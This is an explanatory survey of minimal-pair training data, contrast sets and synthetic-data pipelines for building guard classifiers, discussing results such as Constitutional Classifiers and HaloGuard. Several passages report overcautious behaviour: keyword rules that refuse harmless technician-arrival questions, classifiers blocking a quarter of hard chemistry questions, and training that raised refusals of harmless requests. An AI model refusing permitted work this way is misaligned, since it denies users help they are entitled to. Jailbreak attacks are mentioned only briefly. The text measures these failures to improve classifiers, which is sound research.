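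They tested the idea by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. If the edited words are like x₁, scrambling them should reduce accuracy most on unfamiliar kinds of text, while scrambling the other words should reduce it little there or even raise it. The word-frequency classifier's results fit this prediction. Scrambling the edited words lowered accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp. Scrambling the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp.

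Scrambling the edited words reduced BERT's accuracy on Yelp by 31.4 points, while scrambling the other words reduced it by 13.6. This supports the claim that editors find the words that matter, but gives weaker support to the claim that everything else is a harmful distraction. The researchers call the analysis speculative because real text doesn't divide neatly into two features.

### Pairs protect only against the edits they contain

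Joshi and He (2021) use a similar linear model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* to dispute the fourth step of the argument. Several features usually determine a label, but an editor making the smallest change will alter only one. The others stay the same while the label changes, as surface cues do, so the classifier learns to ignore them too.

Suppose every pair for the three-condition version of the employee-location rule changes only whether the coordinates are a technician's or the head office's. The classifier then learns that it matters whose coordinates a message gives, but not that the rule applies only when the coordinates are exact and the reader is a customer.

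Joshi and He calculated when training on pairs that edit only some of the deciding features produces a larger error than training on ordinary data. They give the deciding features a combined strength of 1, measured as the squared length of the vector of their average values, and give the surface cues the same strength. The pairs then do worse if the edited features account for less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767, of the deciding strength. The exact threshold depends on the simplified set-up, but the result suggests that editing half of the deciding strength may not be enough.

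They then sorted the inference pairs from the 2019 experiment by type of edit and trained RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples.

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
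| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Pairs with replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on replaced or inserted words helped with the same type of edit and hurt with the other types shown. Training on replaced phrases helped more broadly, probably because it is a loose category that includes many single-word changes. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, however, pairs with replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit the researchers tested.

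Pairs can also strengthen a cue already in the data. Hypotheses with "no" or "not" were mostly contradictions in the original inference data, and the editors' revisions made the imbalance worse. On items that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary examples and 55.7% after training on pairs.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, had already found a similar weakness on negation. Training on 8,300 original and revised items gave no better accuracy on unfamiliar text than training on 8,300 ordinary items. The set with revisions contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. The second item in a pair mostly repeats the first, so a developer who writes pairs gets less varied language.

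Whether that exchange is worth it depends on how much data the developer has and how good the model already is. Joshi and He found that the inference pairs beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. On unfamiliar text, the pairs made almost no difference to BERT (60.2% against 59.7%) and made RoBERTa worse (70.0% against 73.8%). Current models are far stronger than either and presumably need less help with general cues such as negation. But a model can't learn from pretraining where a particular firm wants its rule to stop applying, and a firm with a new rule often has far fewer than 2,000 examples.

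### When the edited word becomes the cue

In this line of work, the classifiers most like a guard model detect hate speech and sexism. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained BERT on posts and their minimally edited counterparts, then tested it on posts that mention gender or other identities. The sexism classifier missed 33% of harmful posts, down from 64%, but wrongly flagged 37% of harmless ones, up from 16%. The hate speech classifier's error rates changed in the same directions but by less, with wrongly flagged harmless posts rising from 36% to 43%.

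A likely reason is that the edits often changed the identity words themselves. A classifier trained on such pairs learns that these words matter, but not that people also use them to describe themselves or report abuse.

The keyword example has the same weakness. If none of its permitted requests mentions an employee, the rule "refuse anything about an employee" scores 100% on all three versions of the data. An assistant that learned this rule would refuse to tell a customer when the technician will arrive. The data lacks a near miss that still mentions the technician but asks for an arrival time instead of coordinates.

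Sen and colleagues found that training hate speech classifiers on a mixture of edits to identity words and more general edits, such as adding a negation, lowered the rate of false alarms without lowering overall performance on a test suite built for such classifiers.

### More varied edits and longer rewrites

If pairs fail because the edits are too alike, an obvious fix is to vary them. A language model can write many edits quickly, but it tends to repeat the same kinds. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to change the label of the hypothesis "My taxes are $135". Without help, it wrote "My taxes are not $135". They then used a search system to find naturally written text with the opposite label and gave GPT-3 words from that text as suggestions. This time it wrote "My taxes are probably over $135".

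On HANS, a test where words shared between premise and hypothesis suggest the wrong answer, a classifier trained without pairs scored 68.2%. Adding GPT-3's unaided edits to the training data lowered its score to 64.4%, while adding the guided edits raised it to 72.6%. In sentiment classification, the guided edits improved accuracy on one outside test by 6.2 points.

These gains came even though about 40% of the labels were wrong in the samples Dixit and colleagues checked by hand. But the generated examples were only 3% of the training data for inference and 7% for sentiment. A classifier for one firm's rule may learn almost entirely from generated cases. Their labels would still need checking, because there wouldn't be as many correct examples to outweigh the errors.

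In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) dropped the requirement that edits be minimal. Their generator had to reuse the main concepts of a review sentence, such as "movie" and "plot devices", but could otherwise write a new sentence with the opposite sentiment. They compared this with two automatic methods that make small edits, using 2,203 generated sentences from each. On a second set of film reviews, training with the looser rewrites gave about 92% accuracy, compared with 89.7% and 89.2% with the small edits and 90.3% with no generated data. Human edits gave 91.0% on those reviews, but did better than the looser rewrites on Twitter posts and on contrast sets, which are expert-edited test cases.

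When the researchers stopped requiring rewrites to keep the concepts, accuracy dropped on nearly all the tests, and they concluded that an intermediate degree of similarity works best. This fits the original argument, since a longer rewrite covers more of the features that decide the label but keeps fewer irrelevant ones constant. In a hand-checked sample, only about half of the rewrites from one version of the system had changed the sentiment.

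*CoBA* (2025) moves further from the minimal pair by having a language model break a text into short statements of who did what, and using these to write new examples that counter several surface cues at once. Its experiments suggest that data written to correct one classifier's reliance on such cues may not help another.

### Pairs written by language models

Early automatic methods were poor substitutes for human editors. Kaushik and colleagues used four systems to reverse the sentiment of reviews. BERT models trained on the results scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same amount of ordinary data and 83.3% after training on human edits.

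Better generators closed much of this gap. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) found in *People Make Better Edits* that ChatGPT's edits worked almost as well as human ones for training sexism and hate speech classifiers. Two weaker generators did badly, mainly because their edits were too small to change the label. One of them turned a sexist remark about "female engineering teachers" into the same remark about "female managers teachers", and the result went into the training set labeled as harmless.

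Repeated feedback can make the generator cross the boundary more often. *iFlip* (2026) reports that, on average, this nearly doubled the rate of successful label changes compared with asking a model once, though the edits became larger.

Larger edits are more likely to change surface cues along with the intended feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this problem in reward models, which score an assistant's answers. A language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect. The method then attaches some pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie, to train the reward model not to favor an answer for other differences between the two.

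*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, December 2025) tested the whole procedure with current generators. It first identified two-word phrases in the hypotheses that predicted the label by themselves. "Nobody is", for example, appeared 1,784 times in the training data, always in a contradiction. For 14,631 items containing such phrases, GPT-5-mini rewrote the premise with as few changes as possible so that the same hypothesis had a different label. The hypothesis "The boys are outside" became false when the rewritten premise put the boys' trampoline "inside". Two judge models, one of them also GPT-5-mini, had to approve each new item.

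The two members of each pair have the same hypothesis but different labels, so a classifier that reads only the hypothesis must get at least one of them wrong. A classifier's score was the share of test pairs where it got both members right.

| Training | Both members right | Accuracy on original test items |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 63.5% | 89.4% |
| Further training on pairs only | 81.0% | 84.1% |
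| Further training on pairs mixed with original data | 81.0% | 88.4% |

Mixing in an equal amount of original data, resampled in each round of training, prevented most of the decline in performance on ordinary items without reducing the gain on pairs.

The gain is harder to interpret because the test pairs came from the same generator and judges as the training pairs, target the same kind of phrase, and also change only the premise. In Joshi and He's experiments, classifiers trained on pairs did well under these conditions but often failed on other types of edit. Román Jaimes used a single small classifier and reports no results on text from outside the original dataset. The 81.0% therefore shows only that a classifier can learn from model-written pairs to stop relying on known phrases. For the employee-location rule, a classifier could similarly learn from pairs that swap technicians for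 offices, pass a test made of more such pairs, and still refuse to say when the technician will arrive.

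## How to tell a learned boundary from a surface cue

Several rules may fit both the training data and test cases that resemble it, so a high score on those cases can't show which rule a model has learned. A guard model for the employee-location rule might score 98% because it checks whose coordinates a message gives, or because it permits any message that mentions an office. To tell these apart, a tester needs cases where the two rules give different answers. Researchers use five main kinds of test to look for such cases, and a model that has learned the wrong rule can pass any of them.

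| Test | Example for the employee-location rule | A wrong rule that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| New cases from the same generator | The model that wrote the training conversations writes 300 more | "Permit anything that mentions an office", if the generator's permitted cases always do |
| Cases written by people | The firm's staff write requests like those they get from customers | "Forbid anything with the word 'coordinates'", if the staff use the word as the generator does |
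| Contrast set | Someone who knows the rule edits test cases so that the label changes | Any rule that goes wrong only on a condition nobody edited |
| Rewordings that keep the label | "Where exactly is my repairman?" replaces "Give me the technician's coordinates" | "Forbid everything" |
| New rules | The guard model has to enforce a rule about customers' medical records | "Forbid anything that looks like personal data" |

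If the model does well on new cases from the same generator, it hasn't just memorised its training set. If it gets 300 out of 300 right, its error rate is probably below 1%, but only on cases that this generator would write. These cases have all the same source artefacts as the training data, and Mazza and Levi found a gap between synthetic and human tests.

Test cases written by people avoid the generator's patterns but introduce human ones. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) mentions a well-known inference dataset in which the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples of entailment. Because this is true of both the training set and the test set, a classifier can treat those words as evidence against entailment without losing accuracy on the test.

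### Scoring both sides of a pair

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test made only of forbidden requests. Testing the model on minimal pairs reveals the problem if the tester counts a pair as correct only when the model responds correctly to both requests. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs counted as correct.

Let a be the model's accuracy on the positive cases and b its accuracy on the near misses. Let p be the share of pairs with both sides right and w the share with both sides wrong. Adding a and b counts the first kind of pair twice, pairs with one side right once, and the last kind not at all:

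a + b = 2p + (1 − p − w), so p = a + b − 1 + w

Since w can't be negative, p is at least a + b − 1. It is also at most the smaller of a and b. A model that is 90% accurate on each side therefore gets between 80% and 90% of pairs right.

| Model | Forbidden side | Permitted side | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each request | 50% | 50% | 25% |
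| 90% on each side, independent errors | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Any model that ignores the edited feature gives both members of a pair the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right. Its average accuracy is 50% and its pair accuracy is zero, compared with the 25% pair accuracy expected from random guessing.

The formula also helps diagnose errors. If a model scores 90% on each side and 90% on pairs, then w, the share of pairs in which it gets both sides wrong, is 10%. In those pairs, it gives out the technician's location and withholds the head office's. A tester should read them first, because swapped labels would produce the same pattern.

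A model can score well on pair accuracy by relying on a cue that the edits introduced, such as the words "head office" in every near miss. The result therefore depends on who chose the edits and how varied they are.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues define a contrast set as a sample of cases close to a given test item, usually with a different label. They wanted edits from people who understood what each dataset was supposed to test, so researchers who knew the datasets well, in most cases the people who had built them, edited items from ten test sets by hand. Most edits took one to three minutes. The researchers didn't use a model in the editing because they didn't want the sets to reflect one model's weaknesses.

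Their score, contrast consistency, extends pair accuracy to sets of any size: the model must get the original and every edited version right. These are four of the ten results, all from models that were strong at the time:

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
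| Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Statements about two images | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

The edited items weren't much harder for people. On film reviews, researchers who hadn't written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

Each film review had one edited version, so the formula for pairs applies. The two accuracies imply a pair accuracy of at least 78.0%. The reported figure is only slightly lower, presumably because of rounding or differences in which reviews each score covers. So w was close to zero, and when the classifier failed on a pair, it had almost always missed the edit and given both versions the same sentiment.

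A grammar test produced a more extreme result. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words belong with "ate", while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they belong with "spaghetti". A parser that scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark got both versions right in only 17.3% of these pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser could almost never change its analysis based on the words after the preposition.

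"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" states the main limitation of the method: contrast sets "only have negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model's boundary is wrong near that item, but a pass doesn't show that it is right, because nobody can label every possible case nearby.

Gardner and colleagues kept contrast sets out of training because a model could learn new shortcuts from them. A developer who trains on generated pairs runs this risk, and so needs test edits from someone who hasn't copied the generator's kinds of edit.

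### Rewordings and close variants

An edit in a contrast set should usually change the model's answer, but a rewording should not. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on rewordings of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Median accuracy on the original wording was 93.8%. Of the problems a model answered correctly in that wording, the median model got 18% wrong under at least one other wording, with a range of 8% to 82% across models.

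Rewording also turned some failures into successes. Of the problems the median model failed in the original wording, it solved 64% in at least one other wording. A single phrasing is therefore a noisy measure of where a model's boundary lies, and can make the model look worse or better than it is.

A model that refuses everything gives the same answer however a request is worded. To rule out such a model, a tester can reword both members of each minimal pair and count the resulting group as correct only if every answer is right. This standard is much stricter than average accuracy. If each of the k answers in a group has an error rate of e, the share of groups with every answer right can be as low as 1 − ke.

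*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far scores fall when models must answer every version of a question correctly, and do so repeatedly. Its 544 questions are easy for people and form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% under the stricter standard, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

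Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that gets 97% of answers right, with independent errors, would get four out of four right about 89% of the time. Asking each question twice would lower this to 78%. The best models did better than that despite the repeats, so their errors must have clustered in particular questions or families. Clustered errors are easier to find and describe than scattered ones, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone testing a rule.

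The exam provides little direct evidence about the boundaries of rules. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and only 13 of the families test whether a model can follow strict prohibitions or formatting instructions. The researchers also kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so failures are more common than they would be among easy questions in general. But the strongest models of late 2026 still drop from 97% to 86%, and a firm that tests each request once would miss this.

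### Rules the model has not seen

When a guard model reads a rule along with each conversation, a tester can replace the rule, as Hoover and colleagues did, to check whether the model applies the rule it is given or a pattern it learned in training.

Reversing the rule makes the test stricter, because a model that relies on prior expectations should then fail. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for social intelligence in everyday encounters between people and robots, includes scenarios with explicitly stated norms and a version with the norms reversed. Of the 57 passes under the original norms, 56 were still passes under the reversed norms. For the appliance repair firm, the reversed rule might permit employees' coordinates and forbid those of offices. A guard model that follows the text should then swap its verdicts on every technician–office pair. Reversal isn't a suitable test for an assistant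 trained on one fixed rule, because its training gives it no reason to expect the change.

It is harder to say what makes a rule new. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) studied this in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, using a game in which the learner works out what a made-up adjective such as "wudsy" means. The objects differ in size, colour and shape. The hidden rule might be "blue or small", or it might depend on the other objects shown, as in "the only blue object". The learner labels a group of one to five objects, sees the correct labels, then moves on to the next group, for about 75 objects in all. The 112 rules and the human results came from an earlier experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues (2016).

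For 34 of the rules, the learner only needs to combine an object's own features using words such as "and", "or" and "not". On the last quarter of the objects for these rules, GPT-4 got 98.7% of labels right and people got 93.2%. On the other 78 rules, many of which compare objects with one another, GPT-4 scored 73.7% and people 79.2%.

The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model, Gemma 7B, to reproduce people's answers. In one version, they withheld 20 of the 112 rules, chosen at random. On those 20, this version matched people's answers about as well as a version tuned on all 112, and clearly better than the original Gemma. If tuning had taught it only a separate trick for each rule, it should have done worse on the rules it hadn't seen.

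This is good evidence against memorised tricks, but weaker evidence that the model can learn new kinds of rule. The model was scored on how closely it matched people's answers, including their mistakes, so a high score doesn't mean its labels were correct. The withheld rules also shared parts with the training rules. For example, Loo and colleagues mention the withheld rule "circle xor (not blue)", where "xor" means one or the other but not both. The training rules included "not (circle xor blue)". Both rules pick out blue circles and everything that is neither blue nor a circle. The model saw only objects and labels, so that withheld rule wasn't new to it.

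Two further rules used concepts missing from all 112 rules: whether an object has the most common or the least common colour in its group. The tuned model behaved almost exactly like the untuned one on these. Adding the "least common" rule to the tuning data raised the fit to people's answers on the "most common" rule from 0 to only 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match. Two rules are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that testers should say which concepts their new rules share with the old ones. A guard model trained on home addresses that then passes a test on medical records may have learned about personal data, but it could still fail on a rule about refunds.

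### Comparing the stated rule with the behaviour

Another way to look for a wrong rule is to have the model state the rule it is using. Loo and colleagues had GPT-4 do this before labelling each group of objects. On the 34 simpler rules, its labels were 93.4% correct in the last quarter and agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time. But its final stated rule was equivalent to the true one for only 15 of the 34 rules (44.1%).

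The mistakes in GPT-4's stated rules resemble badly learned boundaries. When the rule was "blue or green", GPT-4 stated a rule that left out blue circles but fitted 95% of the labels seen so far. When the rule was "blue or small", it answered "small (triangle or rectangle)", which fitted 70%. Classification accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. However, a stated rule is only another output of the model, and a model may label examples correctly while describing the rule badly.

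In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried to train away gaps between how a model describes its behavior and how it answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what it will and won't write for a category of requests, and under which conditions. In a separate conversation, they gave it an actual request from that category. A jury of language models with different ethical outlooks scored whether the answer fitted the description. They then used the scores as rewards to train the model to change its descriptions, its answers or both.

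To test the descriptions, the researchers had another model, Gemini, read each one and write two new requests, one that the assistant should refuse according to its description and one that it should answer. Before training, the assistant refused 36% of the requests it should refuse. After training on the descriptions, it refused 92% of them and answered 99% of the requests it should answer, so by the formula above it behaved as described on both requests in 91% to 92% of pairs. Training on the answers instead raised the refusal rate only to 62%, probably because the descriptions remained vague.

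Training the answers made the assistant safer. The success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, fell from 15% to 0.5%. But the assistant also refused 10% of non-toxic requests, up from 1%. Pres and colleagues call this increase small, but it suggests that part of the safety gain came from refusing more in general.

An assistant's description of its policy can also easily match its behaviour without being useful. An assistant that claims to refuse everything, and does, is consistent. In early attempts, the assistant often described its policy as "be safe" in every situation, which fits almost any behaviour. The researchers countered this by asking for specific conditions and penalising unnecessary refusals. They also found that training needs requests on both sides of the boundary. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that there was little refusal behaviour to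 describe, so a vague description could score as well as a precise one.

A model's description of its own behavior may be precise and accurate, yet show that the model learned the wrong boundary. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model whose self-description is that it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If that is true, the model relies on a surface cue. Knowing this would help a developer, who would still have to compare the description with the intended rule.

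### Whether passing the tests is enough

One could argue that learning a rule is nothing more than being able to pass every such test. We usually judge people that way. A firm that wants to know whether a receptionist understands the employee-location rule looks at what the receptionist tells customers. We also don't require people to explain the rule well. Piantadosi and colleagues found that participants' descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying. If two guard models would give the same verdict on every possible conversation, the firm has no practical reason to care how each one reaches it.

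Two rules can match on every object in a test without matching on every possible object. When the true rule in the adjective game was "not circle", GPT-4 gave it as "triangle or rectangle". Loo and colleagues count this as a match, since the game has only three shapes and both rules cover the same objects in it. No test built from those shapes could tell the rules apart, but a pentagon would, since it satisfies only "not circle". In philosophical terms, the rules have the same extension within the game, meaning the objects they cover, but different intensions, meaning the conditions that determine what they cover.

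The argument works as a definition if the tests include every possible case, but nobody can run that many. If it refers only to the tests someone has actually run, it is false because, as Gardner and colleagues explain, passing a test leaves nearby cases unchecked.

That gap is the best argument for looking inside the model. Suppose researchers found a signal inside a guard model that tracks whose coordinates a message gives, and showed that changing only that signal reverses the verdict. They would then have some reason to expect correct verdicts in a hospital, even if every test conversation came from a repair firm. Loo and colleagues think the best evidence about which logical concepts a model uses may come from this kind of research, called mechanistic interpretability. Xue and colleagues also use hidden states, the intermediate values a model computes, as evidence about refusal triggers.

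A model can represent a feature internally without using it, so the experiment has to change that representation rather than just detect it. Even then, the effect may hold only for the conversations that the researchers examined.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested whether several kinds of explanation helped GPT-4 predict another model's answers to new questions. Two of the explanations were based on the model's internal workings, one on its attention patterns and the other on its gradients. Averaged across topics, none of the methods did better than giving GPT-4 no explanation. The two models studied were small and the methods are now old, so the result doesn't show that current interpretability methods would fail.

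The standard Mills and colleagues used is still sensible for guard models. They put unfamiliar phrases in the test questions because someone can often predict behaviour on familiar cases by comparing them with known answers, without understanding the model. An internal account of a guard model should likewise predict its verdicts on conversations unlike those used to develop the account. If it does, it gives the firm a reason to trust the model on cases nobody has tried, which the five tests don't. Otherwise, the firm is better off putting the effort into more varied test cases.

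## How models generate cases on both sides of a rule

Developers usually have a language model write these varied cases. If they just ask for conversations that break the employee-location rule and conversations that don't, the model tends to return the most typical ones, such as one that gives a technician's coordinates and one that gives a repair price. Developers therefore divide the work into smaller steps that push the model towards less obvious cases.

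### The usual pipeline

Systems differ in the order of the steps and in which ones they include, but a full pipeline for the employee-location rule would look like this:

1. Split the rule into parts, such as whose position a message gives, how exact it is and who receives it.
2. Choose a label at random, before any case exists. Suppose it is "no violation".
3. Have the generator write a case for that label and one of the parts, such as an agent giving a customer the head office's coordinates.
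4. Have it write the counterpart, in which the agent gives a technician's coordinates instead.
5. Vary the wording of both, for example by paraphrasing or translating them.
6. Have other models or people check that each case deserves its label.
7. Remove duplicates.
8. Train the classifier, holding some cases back for testing.

Choosing the label first lets the developer control how many examples fall on each side of the rule. Leaks are rare in ordinary conversations, so a firm that collected transcripts and labelled them afterwards might read thousands to find a few. The drawback is that the generator may write a conversation that doesn't match its label, as it did with the washing-machine example.

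Suppose the generator misses its intended label in 20% of cases, and each judge checking the labels is right 90% of the time. If one judge has to approve every case, 2.7% of the accepted labels are wrong. If two judges have to approve, the figure falls to 0.3%, provided they err independently. Two judges who make the same mistakes would be no better than one. Adding the second independent judge also raises the share of correctly labelled cases that are rejected from 10% to 19%. These are probably the difficult cases near the boundary, which the developer most wanted.

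Removing duplicates can do similar damage. The two halves of a minimal pair are almost the same text, so a filter that deletes similar texts may delete one of them. The filter should treat the pair as a unit.

An even mix of labels also differs from real traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 breaks the rule and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the firm gets about 50 false alarms for each real leak. Developers therefore also need ordinary conversations to decide how confident the classifier must be before it blocks anything.

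### Lists of permitted and forbidden content

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out the approach that later systems adapted. They built guard models to stop Anthropic's assistant Claude from helping with chemical and other weapons, even when users try to trick it. Their constitution has two lists. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

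A model that lacks the usual refusal training writes requests for the entries on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The developers then expand the data by translating it, paraphrasing it, and adding known tricks for getting past safeguards. They also add a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text.

The entries on the two lists aren't matched, so many of the harmless cases are not near misses. A question about high-school chemistry, for example, differs from a request to purify a restricted chemical in several ways. The harmless cases were still valuable. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without the data from the harmless list but kept the pool of ordinary text, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks. Including the list improved robustness by over 40%.

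Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful requests, probably because its developers limit how many harmless requests it may block. If the classifier mistakes chemistry lessons for weapons requests, the developers can meet that limit only by raising the confidence required to block a request, which lets more attacks through.

Sharma and colleagues also removed parts of the harmless list one at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless material on other subjects, and harmful material unrelated to chemistry. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the one that checks answers, but no single part was the most important for both classifiers. The experiment is good evidence that specifying what a rule permits helps, but it doesn't show that most of the benefit comes from the permitted cases closest to the boundary.

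Adding poorly chosen positive cases made the classifiers refuse too much. The developers had a model invent new attacks and first trained on every attack that had produced something harmful, but many of these hadn't obtained an answer to the forbidden question. The developers then kept only the attacks that had obtained one, and added a nearly equal number of harmless questions about the same dangerous topics.

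The cost in wrongly blocked requests depends heavily on which requests one counts.

| Classifier | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Early prototype, several kinds of weapon | All Claude.ai traffic | About 44% |
| Improved version, several kinds of weapon | All Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | All Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 points more than without it |
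| Improved version, chemical weapons only | Users' harmless chemistry questions | 3.4 points more than without it |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | Chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder science test | 26.05% |

The increase of 0.38 points amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Most traffic has nothing to do with chemistry, so an average over all of it is a poor measure of errors near the boundary. A classifier that blocks a quarter of difficult chemistry questions can have a very low overall error rate if few people ask them. Sharma and colleagues attribute the high figure mainly to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry, and larger classifiers generally did better.

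The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues), has a much lower refusal rate. Its classifiers were trained on synthetic data made in the same way, and the final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the compute required.

This improvement can't be attributed to better data, because the design of the system changed. The new classifiers read an answer together with the request that prompted it. A check of Claude's internal activations that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The 0.05% figure is also an average over all traffic, so it doesn't show how often the new system blocks a chemist with a difficult question.

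### One harmless mirror for each harmful category

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an attempt to match the two sides much more closely. The company Astroware AI built the guard model to check requests before they reach an assistant, and released it for anyone to use. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, of which 524 cover broadly harmless subjects such as cooking and programming. The other 2,416 belong to 29 policies on harmful subjects. Each policy also lists neighbouring uses that the guard should permit.

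For every harmful subcategory, the developers wrote one harmless mirror with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary. For example, the subcategory on choosing flammable substances for arson lists "accelerant" and "pour pattern" as words that harmful and harmless requests share. It also lists the legitimate uses most easily confused with arson, such as analysing a fire investigation report. The mirror replaces the harmful purpose with a legitimate one from a fixed list of nine, including history, law, journalism and forensic work.

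The finished dataset has about 1.26 million records.

| Kind of record | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless but near a boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Harmless and unrelated to any one policy | 216,137 | 17.2% |

Some records in the middle row are unpaired. The larger pool from which the developers drew their data contained 155,769 harmless twins. A harmful request and its twin differ in both purpose and the amount of practical detail requested, so they aren't minimal pairs. The brief for each twin names four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or similar references. Requests written from these briefs may therefore contain such references much more often than harmful requests do, which would give the classifier a new surface cue.

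To guard against cues of this kind, the developers put the same disguises, such as role play or a block of code, on harmful and harmless requests, so that the disguise wouldn't predict the label. They also kept each request, its mirror and all their variants and translations together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the classifier might have done well on the test by recognising topics from training, without having learned the boundary.

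In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful requests, without harmless counterparts, and the classifier learned to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Translating the harmless requests too reduced the problem but didn't remove it. On a multilingual test, the smaller released model still wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages, compared with 16.2% in a group of mostly European languages.

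On seven English benchmarks, this smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best competing open model. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. For the model with 4 billion parameters, *HaloGuard 1.0* gives an F1 of about 92 but two conflicting sets of error rates. In one set, the model wrongly flagged 4.7% of safe prompts and missed 7.7% of harmful ones, and in the other, the rates were 3.5% and 9.6%. Depending on which set is correct, the larger model either catches more harmful prompts than the smaller one with slightly more false alarms, or raises fewer false alarms without catching more harmful prompts.

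None of these results isolates the effect of the pairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports no comparison with a model trained without the harmless mirrors (an ablation), so the lead over other models could have other causes. The developers modelled many of their prompts on the training portions of existing collections, and four of the seven benchmarks come from the same collections. The larger model's biggest leads, 8.9 points on ToxicChat and 7.3 on WildGuardTest, were on two of these four. Familiarity with the source collections is a less likely explanation for its 6.4-point lead on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which isn't among the listed sources.

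The developers also reviewed 1,420 of the smaller model's apparent mistakes and concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5% of them. One benchmark, for example, labeled "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful. After these corrections, the model's rate of missed harm fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls the corrected scores conservative, but the review covered only cases where the model and the benchmark disagreed, so any case where both made the same mistake still counted as a success. The reviewers also judged every case by the constitution used to generate the training data. This is a reasonable test of whether the model learned that constitution, but not of whether the constitution's boundaries are in the right place.

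### Verifying labels by debate

Mazza and Levi designed BARRED for a firm with one rule and no labelled data. The generator first proposes dimensions, which are ways cases can differ that affect whether the rule applies. It then lists many possible values for each dimension and estimates the probability of each, which makes it more likely to list less obvious values. For the employee-location rule, one value is that the coordinates belong to a landmark or other general location with no link to staff.

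The system then draws a dimension, a value and a target label at random. The generator writes a difficult case to match, with a reason for the label. Next comes a debate between three further agents, all run on the same model as the generator, GPT-5-mini:

- An advocate argues for the target label and never changes its position.
- A lenient judge is quick to find that the rule's condition holds.
- A strict judge allows no flexibility in interpretation.

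The judges first assess the case separately. If they don't both choose the target label, they read the other agents' arguments and vote again. The case enters the training set only if both judges choose the target label in the same round. Otherwise the generator receives the objections and rewrites the case, keeping the same label and value. The system discards the case after a limited number of failed attempts.

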